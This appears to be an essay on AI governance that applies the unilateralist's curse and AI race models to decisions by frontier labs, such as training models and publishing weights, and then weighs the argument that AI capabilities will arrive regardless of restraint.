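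The vote could be widened further to include everyone the step would affect. Bostrom and colleagues give a case in which two of three capable agents are in favour while nearly all of the millions affected are against. The vote could instead include anyone competent to judge. Secrecy makes both options harder, since outsiders can't vote on whether to release information they aren't allowed to see. In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that insiders could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret, though this relies heavily on the insiders' honesty and imagination.

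One can also argue for excluding some capable agents from the vote. If four countries promise to respect the result and a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth vote on what the others may do. Excluding it may also give it a reason to make the same promise. Bostrom and colleagues leave all these questions open, which is a serious gap, because who gets to vote can easily decide the result.

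### The Asilomar moratorium

Bostrom and colleagues' main example of a group that stopped and decided together comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) lists fears that this could cause new plagues, alter human evolution and irreversibly damage the environment. Paul Berg, an American biochemist, led the effort to address these fears.

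In April 1974 he met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, the group asked colleagues everywhere to stop recombinant DNA research until an international conference could assess the dangers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

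This is impressive, since any capable laboratory could have broken the pause. The request was also fairly easy to accept, because the pause would last about seven months and end with a conference where opponents could argue their case. A scientist who thought the fears exaggerated therefore gave up little by waiting. An indefinite halt is a much larger request.

The choice of participants at Asilomar was questionable too. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) discusses some notable absences, including that of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and who, Cobb argues, would have deepened the discussion of that threat. A group can also lift the curse among its own members and still decide in its own interest. The scientists at Asilomar weren't thinking only of public safety. *Trust in Science*,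 an article on whether Asilomar is a good model for today's gene editing, quotes Berg's later admission that they feared a public debate would bring crippling restrictions on molecular biology.

### Ellsberg and the mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the most awkward objection, which is that much progress seems to have come from people who defied their contemporaries. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that revealed how hopeless the American position was. Most of the people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

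Bostrom and colleagues reply that he might have imagined a larger electorate, including members of the public who would have wanted to know. The reply avoids an unwelcome conclusion but seriously weakens the principle, because a would-be leaker who can choose whose imaginary votes to count can probably find an electorate that agrees with her.

The reasoning behind the threshold offers a better defence. Others' silence is evidence against a step only as far as it reflects their honest judgement of the common good. Ellsberg's colleagues would have risked their careers and prison by leaking the papers, and some had helped run the war. Their silence was weak evidence about whether the public should see the papers, so he had much less reason to correct his own estimate. The same reasoning would count against a leak that many independent colleagues with nothing to lose had considered and rejected.

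As for history in general, Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They add that the curse may have done some good by accident. If scholars of past ages were far too deferential to authority, an opposing bias towards acting alone would have brought them closer to the right balance. In that case, removing the curse while the deference remains could make things worse. The 2013 version offers luck as another explanation, in that humanity in effect made one enormous bet on science and won. It's hard to see what record of success could count against this explanation, so the point about opposing biases is more useful. That point also means that the principle deserves less weight where people already conform too much.

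The 2013 version also raises the worry that the principle could strengthen groups that ought to break up. Members of a criminal cartel who believed they were serving the common good might follow it and stay together. This objection succeeds against any version of the principle that requires people to defer to whatever group they are in. A group's procedure deserves deference only if its members are really trying to serve everyone affected.

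### Is the curse mostly good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, takes the historical objection much further. It argues that loyalty to friends, an instinct to conform, lost funding and sometimes prison already hold back would-be dissenters, and that a principle of conformity would only slow progress further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the post holds that people widely understand the dangers and that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor. Those who want somebody to hold back should therefore argue from the specific harm an action could cause.

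Most of the post's examples aren't cases of the curse. Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis and Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery. Their opponents didn't share their goals, so pooling estimates with them would have made no sense. As one commenter points out, the argument for the curse depends on everyone trying to serve the common good. The examples show that people should sometimes defy bad authorities, which is consistent with the principle of conformity.

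The claim that well-meaning people acting alone hardly matter in dangerous fields is also doubtful. Lewis and colleagues cite a single team that made and published the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, when others might have refrained for biosecurity reasons.

Still, the post is right that people can misuse the idea. It is easy to invoke the "unilateralist's curse" against an unpopular plan without explaining what harm the plan would do. Freitas-Groff raises a milder version of the worry in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*: people may already conform by instinct about as much as the principle requires, so a conscious effort to conform would go too far. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues count against this as a general claim, since their participants usually acted too often. But their finding about blame suggests that it could be true of small groups facing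 obviously high stakes.

### Where institutions already do the work

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument in full and asks where it matters in practice. He says society has often already dealt with the problem. Suppose a researcher searching for drugs by computer finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also cause side effects. She is competing with many others, so the most optimistic researcher will tend to put forward the worst candidates. She should pass the molecule on anyway, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch such mistakes. Similarly, an economy can benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people rightly expect to fail.

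This is the most successful criticism, because it identifies what the examples have in common. The drug researcher can't put a drug on the market by herself, since others will test it and can stop it. So she isn't really in a unilateralist situation, and extra caution from her would mostly waste good drug candidates.

Armstrong is less convincing on cooling the planet with sulphate particles, which a single country could afford to do. He expects long international negotiations to prevent anyone from acting alone, as they have with other shared problems, but he offers little beyond his sense that unilateral action "feels very unlikely". Negotiations can also fail, leaving each country free to act.

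Armstrong names three areas in which nobody should count on such protection. The first is small chances of enormous harm, because such disasters happen too rarely for institutions to learn from them. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended with safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments. The second is poorly regulated industry. In the 1920s no government was equipped to catch the harm from lead in petrol, so the designer of leaded petrol should have been much more careful. The third is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance and which a large company can deliver to many people at once. Armstrong thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, when he was writing, belonged in all three.

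## Whether AI development fits the model

Armstrong expected that institutions would often fail to catch an AI developer's mistake. If so, the curse would do more damage in AI than elsewhere, but AI developers might still not be subject to it. The model of Bostrom and colleagues assumes that agents act for the common good, their errors are independent, an action has the same value whoever takes it, and one agent is enough to take it. Some decisions in AI fit these assumptions much better than others. This section compares three: founding a frontier lab, training a more capable model, and publishing a model's weights.

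### Mixed motives

Frontier labs sell their models, and a company that falls a few months behind may lose money while its rivals make large profits. This commercial pressure matters most for training, because each new model is also the next product. Founding a lab requires investors, who expect a return whatever the founders' aims. Publishing weights looks more public-spirited, since the company gives away something it could have sold, but it can also be a way to undercut rivals who charge for access.

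The proof covers only agents who serve the common good, as a commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* pointed out, but agents who seek profit can also make honest mistakes. Suppose the five agents in the earlier example are labs, and each adds its own expected gain to its estimate of the public value and acts if the total is positive. If the step is worth −1 to the public and 0.5 to the lab, the true total is −0.5, so a lab with perfect information would hold back. With the same errors as in that example, there is an 84% chance that at least one lab acts, and better estimates would bring that chance down toward zero.

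If the private gain is 1.5, a lab with perfect information would go ahead. At least one of the five labs does so 99.7% of the time, and better estimates would only make this certain. So the curse can still apply when labs are moderately self-interested, but it is no longer the right diagnosis once they give more weight to their private gain than to the public harm.

### Shared errors

The labs' errors are unlikely to be independent. Researchers move between the companies, read the same papers, and test similarly built models, so if a standard test misses a dangerous capability, several labs may miss it.

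The effect is easy to calculate. Let each agent's error have two parts, a common part Z that all the agents share and a part of her own. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. The total error stays the same size, so a single agent still goes wrong 15.9% of the time. For N agents,

P(at least one acts) = 1 − average over Z of F((−V* − √ρ × Z) / √(1 − ρ))^N

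With five agents and V* = −1, this gives the middle column of the table. The last column gives the error rate if the five average their estimates and act together.

| Correlation between errors | At least one of five acts alone | The five act on their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 9.8% |
| 1 (identical) | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Five agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as likely to produce a wrongful step as three independent agents. If their errors are identical, they are in effect one agent, and the curse disappears. Treating AI labs as independent in this model therefore exaggerates the problem.

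But shared errors also make the remedy less effective, because averaging cancels out separate mistakes but not a mistake that everyone makes. Agreement becomes less reassuring too. Five independent agents would all wrongly approve the step in about 0.01% of cases, compared with about 1.5% at a correlation of 0.5. Another commenter on the same post imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion on some topic from one guru. A headcount would show overwhelming support for the guru's view, although it is a single opinion. If five labs are satisfied with a model because they all ran the same test, an evaluator using a different method would add more information than another lab repeating that test.

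### "Better us than them"

In the model, a step has the same value whoever takes it. This assumption fits the founding of a lab worst, because founders often argue that their lab will be better than the others. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites Amodei's argument for keeping Anthropic at the frontier and Musk's presentation of xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

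Tan puts this reasoning into algebra. Let π_self be the probability, in a lab's own view, that its system would be safe, π_rival the same for its rival's system, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each of them. If the lab believes that one of the two will certainly go first, it has an extra reason to be the one, worth

D × (π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If D is 200 and the lab thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, the premium is 20, on top of any profit. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to build it first.

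Tan says this formalises the unilateralist's curse, but unlike the curse, it doesn't depend on a mistake. In Tan's formula, a lab could correctly estimate that it is ten percentage points safer than its rival and still rush because it expects the rival to deploy.

A related mistake does resemble the curse. Suppose five labs are equally careful, and each compares itself with the others, with an error that is equally likely to be in its favor or against it. Each lab then has an even chance of concluding that it is safer than the others. If the errors are independent, at least one lab will conclude this in 31 cases out of 32. So a lab that joins to protect the world from its competitors may simply be the one that most overestimates its relative safety. Self-serving bias would make the mistake even more common.

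Training partly fits the unilateralist's curse. An AI model that can help someone break into computer networks is dangerous whoever trained it, but the chance that criminals get hold of it depends on the lab's security and choice of customers.

### One release is enough

A founder can't open a frontier lab alone, because investors, researchers and chip suppliers can all refuse. Where several labs already exist, a new one may change the pace of development or the general standard of safety, but it doesn't decide whether anyone develops frontier AI.

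One lab can train a more capable model whatever the others think. This is closer to a unilateralist situation, although the lab can still restrict or withdraw the model afterwards. Labs also face the decision repeatedly, because restraint over one model doesn't settle what happens with the next. If five labs consider the same harmful step three times rather than once, with fresh and independent errors each time, the chance that at least one lab takes it rises from 57.8% to 92.5%.

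Publishing weights fits the unilateralist's curse best, because any company with a sufficiently capable model can do it whatever the others decide, and it can't be undone. It also matters much less which company acts than it would if the weights stayed private. A careful company can test more thoroughly before publication, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

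Well-meaning people can easily disagree about such a release. It lets outside researchers study the model and makes smaller companies less dependent on a few large ones, but it also gives the model to people a lab would have turned away. The case is much like that of the scientists with the airborne virus.

Only companies that already have a model with the relevant capability can publish one, so the group may be small at first. It grows as others catch up (a later section covers how quickly open models do so). In the original example, the chance that at least one agent wrongly acts rises from 29% with two agents to 82% with ten. So even if the companies at the frontier all agree to wait, someone else may still publish a year later. A leak or theft would have the same effect as a deliberate release.

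Once one company has published the weights of a model with a certain capability, a second, similar release changes little. The first release at each new level of capability therefore matters most, and the company that makes it is likely to be the one that sees the least danger or the most benefit.

The previous section's reasoning about thresholds implies that a company about to be the first to publish a model's weights should ask why others with similar models haven't. The reason may be commercial, since a lab that sells access to its model has an incentive to keep the weights secret. Such a lab's decision not to publish is therefore only weak evidence that publication would be dangerous. The same decision would be much stronger evidence if it came from a company that usually publishes its models.

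### Applying the curse to AI

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the curse directly to AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns.

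The point about disagreement seems right, but the figure of 72 is a poor guide to the number of agents in the model, since most of those programmes presumably couldn't afford to train a frontier AI system. "Least cautious" also covers more than the curse does, because it includes people who are careless or greedy, and Rendall and colleagues mention malevolent ones too. All of them would ignore a principle meant for people who want to serve the common good.

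Sceptics offer a simpler explanation, which is that most technology executives want market share and profits, as executives in other industries do. In the sceptics' view, those who go ahead for other reasons think disaster is less likely, or the benefits larger, than safety advocates do. They add that the curse does harm only if the step's true value is negative. If AI is good for the world, having many developers helps to ensure that somebody builds it, and the greater danger is the spoiler case, in which a regulator blocks something valuable.

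The point about true value is correct, but AI development involves many decisions, each with its own value. AI could be enormously beneficial overall even if one model, released this year with weak safeguards, did more harm than good. Someone can therefore consistently want AI and think a given lab is about to make a mistake.

The claim that the labs are ordinary businesses has a testable side. If the labs would prefer everyone to go more slowly but feel unable to do so alone, they should be lobbying for limits on all of them. Sceptics could once point out that they weren't. In the autumn of 2026 Amodei asked for such a law and Altman and Brockman proposed limits of their own, which counts against the idea that their companies are content with the present pace. (It doesn't rule out self-interest, since rules may hurt smaller rivals more.)

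These labs' requests for a law to slow them down also count against the curse as the main explanation of what they do. A lab would have reason to ask for such a law if it went ahead because it feared its rivals, but not if it went ahead because it thought each step was good for the world.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers competing for advantage. In the model, disasters happen even though no developer misjudges the danger.

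In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a team can overtake more skilled rivals just by being reckless.

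Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They are all in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it has also made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n, the extra risk multiplied by its chance of winning. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

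s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if this is greater than 1

When μ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. These choices form a Nash equilibrium. Every team might prefer that all of them be careful, but a team that became careful alone would mostly just lose the race.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so stronger teams take more care than weaker ones.

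If all the capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to more than Δ below the leader's. That isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or 1 if the gap is large enough. This means a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

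The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from these results.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams increases the danger, as one would expect, and so does having more teams. More surprisingly, ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to take risks.

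One exception is that more teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Another exception is that when μ and e are both low, two teams can be safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if they know each other's capabilities and 56% if they don't.

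Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and directing research towards methods that offer little reward for recklessness. All three proposals change what the teams gain by rushing. Better estimates of the danger wouldn't help, since the teams already know how dangerous their choices are.

Among other things, the model leaves out teams' ability to negotiate or see one another's precautions. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than the worst rival victory. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would consider a disaster far worse than that, and teams that shared this view would presumably be more careful.

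### Whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race

Tan argues that it wouldn't. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I, the system is safe with probability π, and the winner takes everything. The player who deploys first expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I

while the other gets none of the prize but suffers the same catastrophe, and so expects −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it drops out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

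For example, let I be 10, π 80% and D 200. Each player will rush to deploy once V passes 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value for that player only if V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", in which players deploy although they expect to lose by it. If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

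Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can hope to survive, so the prospect of a worse war does deter an attack. In the AGI race, the player who waits is just as exposed as the one who deploys.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if its rival races.

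Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and it is fairly clear what building superintelligence would take. According to their formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6, and each does best to pause whatever its rival does if C is at least about 8.9. Between those values, each does best to match the other, so the result depends on trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) likewise describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma.

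A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it pauses when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

Both models assume that a catastrophe would hit everyone, but their conclusions differ because holding back has different effects in each. In Tan's model, if one player waits, the other deploys at the same risk, so waiting prevents nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause can prevent the catastrophe, either because the rival pauses too or because the careful state wins anyway.

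One can check this by putting Tan's assumption into the other model. If the two states are equal, W is 1, and the rival is certain to race and to beat a state that pauses, then pausing is worth −0.15C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. The catastrophe term cancels out again, so racing is better for any value of C.

Tan's assumption suits the last stage of a race, when a rival has a system ready and will clearly use it. It is too pessimistic for earlier stages, when a rival might respond to restraint with restraint. Roussel and colleagues are too optimistic, because they treat a pause as completely safe. Their "moratorium" is closer to careful development than to a ban, since a state that observes it can still win the race to superintelligence.

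The value of winning is also in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks, some of which could arise long after the first AGI. Making the winning system do what its developers intend would remove only one of them. Katzke and Futerman add that a state whose rival seemed close to a decisive military advantage would have reason to sabotage or attack its project. If either argument is right, winning is worth less than it seems, and a pause is easier to justify on selfish grounds.

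Much also depends on what the players believe about each other, because a government that assumes its rival will go ahead regardless may cause it to do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warn that it may start if American talk of a race convinces it that it has to.

### Telling a curse from a race

One can find out which problem a risky step involves by asking two questions about the lab about to take it. Would the lab hold back if its rivals made a verifiable commitment to do the same? Would it hold back if it knew how harmful the step really was, even if its rivals carried on?

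A lab is in a race if only the commitment would make it stop, and it is subject to the curse if only the knowledge would. If either would be enough, the lab may be acting on "better us than them" and overrating its own safety. If neither would, the lab cares more about what it gains from the step than about the harm, and it will stop only if someone makes the step unprofitable or illegal.

Lab leaders' answers to these questions are weak evidence, because it is easy to say that they would slow down if everyone else did. Their behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI paused in September after trouble with its own agents, without waiting for rivals to do the same, so new signs of danger can evidently change a lab's plans in the middle of a race. But its complaint about the competitive disadvantage, and the calls for rules that bind every lab, suggest that competition keeps the pace up. Training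 therefore seems better described as a race, made worse by errors of judgement. The curse is more likely to apply to a company that publishes weights because it believes in openness, since a rival's promise to keep its own models secret would give that company no reason to stop.

The remedies in the previous section suit the curse. Independent testing is especially useful for AI labs because it can catch errors that the labs share. In a race, the players instead need verifiable commitments with penalties for breaking them, or a smaller gap between winning and losing. Tan proposes requiring a developer to deposit a large sum, which it loses if it deploys an AGI without an independent safety certificate, and guaranteeing the runner-up a share of the profits. In the numerical example above, a share of about 44% would remove the players' reason to deploy too early.

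The curse and the race also call for different kinds of openness. Sharing evidence about a model's dangers helps against the curse, but Armstrong and colleagues found that news about who is ahead can make a race more dangerous. Tan expects monitoring to calm the players while AGI is still far off, but to make them race harder if it reveals that one of them is close. A joint limit needs some monitoring to work, so its designers have to plan for how the players will react if one is found to be close to AGI.

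Using the wrong remedy can do harm. If a careful lab mistakes a race for a unilateralist's curse and becomes more reluctant to act, its less careful rivals may act first. If the leading labs mistake a curse for a race and sign an agreement among themselves, the agreement won't stop an enthusiast who was never competing with them from publishing the weights.

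## The argument that the capabilities will arrive anyway

Whether frontier labs are in a race or subject to the unilateralist's curse, a lab's restraint matters only if it changes what happens next. Many people in the industry doubt that it does, because they expect another company to build whatever a scrupulous one declines to build. The scrupulous company would then lose its place without protecting anyone.

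*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest version of this argument. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can slow with barriers but can't stop from reaching the bottom. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a startup that works on automating jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply to work there. They therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make it false.

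Their case comes down to four premises:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, somebody soon invents it.
2. Societies that have never met develop the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. A society can hold back a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage.
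4. AI that can do people's entire jobs offers such an advantage, and nothing else can take its place.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that somebody will build this kind of AI whatever anyone decides now, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. They separately claim that full automation would be good for people because it would bring great wealth and new medical cures.

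### Simultaneous invention

The evidence for the first premise is that separate inventors often invent the same thing at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design.

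These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone. But the order of filing helped decide who got the patent, so even this example doesn't settle who builds a technology first. Nobody was trying to stop Bell or Hall, so we can learn little from their success about what happens when people object.

The examples are also selective, because an invention that was possible for a century before anybody made it leaves no patent dispute. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the case of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The economic and human reasons to hurry were very strong, since bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

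For AI, Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as their example, which OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model of that level first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years later, in 2022.

Two years is very short in the history of technology, but Amodei thinks a delay that long could greatly reduce the danger from AI today. Also, OpenAI's replaceability depends on how much longer the second company would have taken without OpenAI, whereas the example gives the time between a model becoming possible and the first company training it.

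If early developers had held back, the capabilities might not have arrived for quite a while, because several early steps weren't obvious business decisions. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply written for the Cosmos Institute, Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return, and that Google published the design behind modern language models when it might have earned more by keeping it secret. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is how far experts have shortened their forecasts since 2020, but this is weak support because the earlier forecasts may have been wrong. He is right, though, that even when the computing power is available, someone still has to decide to train a model with it.

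### The Aztecs and the Spanish

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. They too had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues take this as a sign that societies have little freedom in how they develop. They also list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented.

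The wheel is an awkward example. Drago points out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

A defender of the second premise could say that carts would have come eventually. That may be true, but a prediction without a time limit is almost impossible to test. Convergence over thousands of years is also weak evidence about whether a company or a government can change what happens in the next ten. In 1519 the Spanish had guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs, who had neither, were at a disadvantage even if they might have invented both eventually.

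The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a more careful claim, the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse, accepts that this may be roughly true over the whole future of a civilisation. But he argues that the order in which technologies arrive depends heavily on chance and choice, and can matter enormously. As far as he can see, people could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas their terrible epidemics.

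Barnett and colleagues say that the order of inventions is roughly fixed too. Their evidence is that some inventions require others, as telescopes require ground lenses. But this doesn't fix the order of inventions that don't require each other, such as telescopes and vaccines. In AI, much may depend on whether reliable ways to test and control a powerful model arrive before the model does, and the essay doesn't show that this order is fixed.

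### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues address two apparent counterexamples to the third premise, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job for nearly the same price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since no conventional weapon is a close substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They accept that human cloning seems to be a real exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage and has been feasible for only about one human generation.

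Their answer on nuclear power is reasonable, but nuclear weapons are a more mixed example than they suggest. Only nine countries have such weapons, and the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak. Sandberg attributes the limited spread to controls on materials and equipment, and above all to political pressure.

Sandberg agrees that the bans on human cloning succeeded because few people wanted it. Some critics of the essay think cloning could be valuable, since a country might gain a great deal by copying its best scientists. Either way, people have held back human cloning for a generation. If they could hold back the most dangerous kinds of AI for as long, nobody would build them until the 2050s.

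Barnett and colleagues also list failed attempts to control technology. In the early nineteenth century, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

Drago objects that the claim has narrowed from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage. He also suspects that it can't be proved wrong, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up wasn't decisive. To test the claim, someone has to estimate what a technology was worth before looking at whether anyone pursued it.

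AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried this. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for the three cases that the group has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
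|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups, which blocked experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local protests that grew into national movements |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives during Covid-19 | Ethics boards, which get the blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

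According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), cooling the planet with solar geoengineering would cost only $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefit. Yet scientists largely avoided the subject for some thirty years. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* recounts that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and that within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. One respected person was enough to end the taboo, much as the unilateralist's curse would lead one to expect.

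Grace has a longer list of valuable technologies that people slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including the recombinant DNA research that scientists halted before Asilomar. Her most sobering example is the vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. US regulators banned human trials of it from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban was quite possibly a terrible mistake, so these cases are evidence that societies can hold a technology back, but not that they do so wisely.

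Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled about 160 candidate cases of such restraint, but says many still need much more analysis. Some may not be restraint. Electric cars, for instance, may have lost to petrol cars a century ago simply because their batteries weren't good enough.

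AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of its cases is that the people who could have acted often stood to gain little. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone nearby, not just the plant's owner. A vaccine maker that finishes two months early saves many lives but may not sell many more doses. AI companies can charge for most of what they produce, so they face a stronger temptation than the actors in these cases did. The third premise still holds in a weaker form, which is that restraint is much harder when whoever breaks it can keep the profits.

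### Where AI falls

Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that they tend to succeed if the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if a single authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, if the rewards are high, or if many parties are involved. He adds that no ban has been completely effective.

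AI has features of both groups. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but several companies and countries are competing for the enormous rewards. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the model is as easy to copy as the encryption software of the 1990s. A government that wants to restrain AI is therefore much more likely to succeed at the training stage than after an open release.

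Those prospects may not last. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) notes that most AI chips are in American data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing fast. It also warns that companies are racing to automate AI research, which could put that research beyond the reach of restrictions. Nobody knows how many chips could spread to how many countries before restrictions stopped working. But if governments can lose the ability to restrain AI, they must have some of it now, which the fourth premise on its own leaves out.

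AI Impacts raises a more serious difficulty. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so preventing most of them prevents most of the danger. A single AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would still not be enough.

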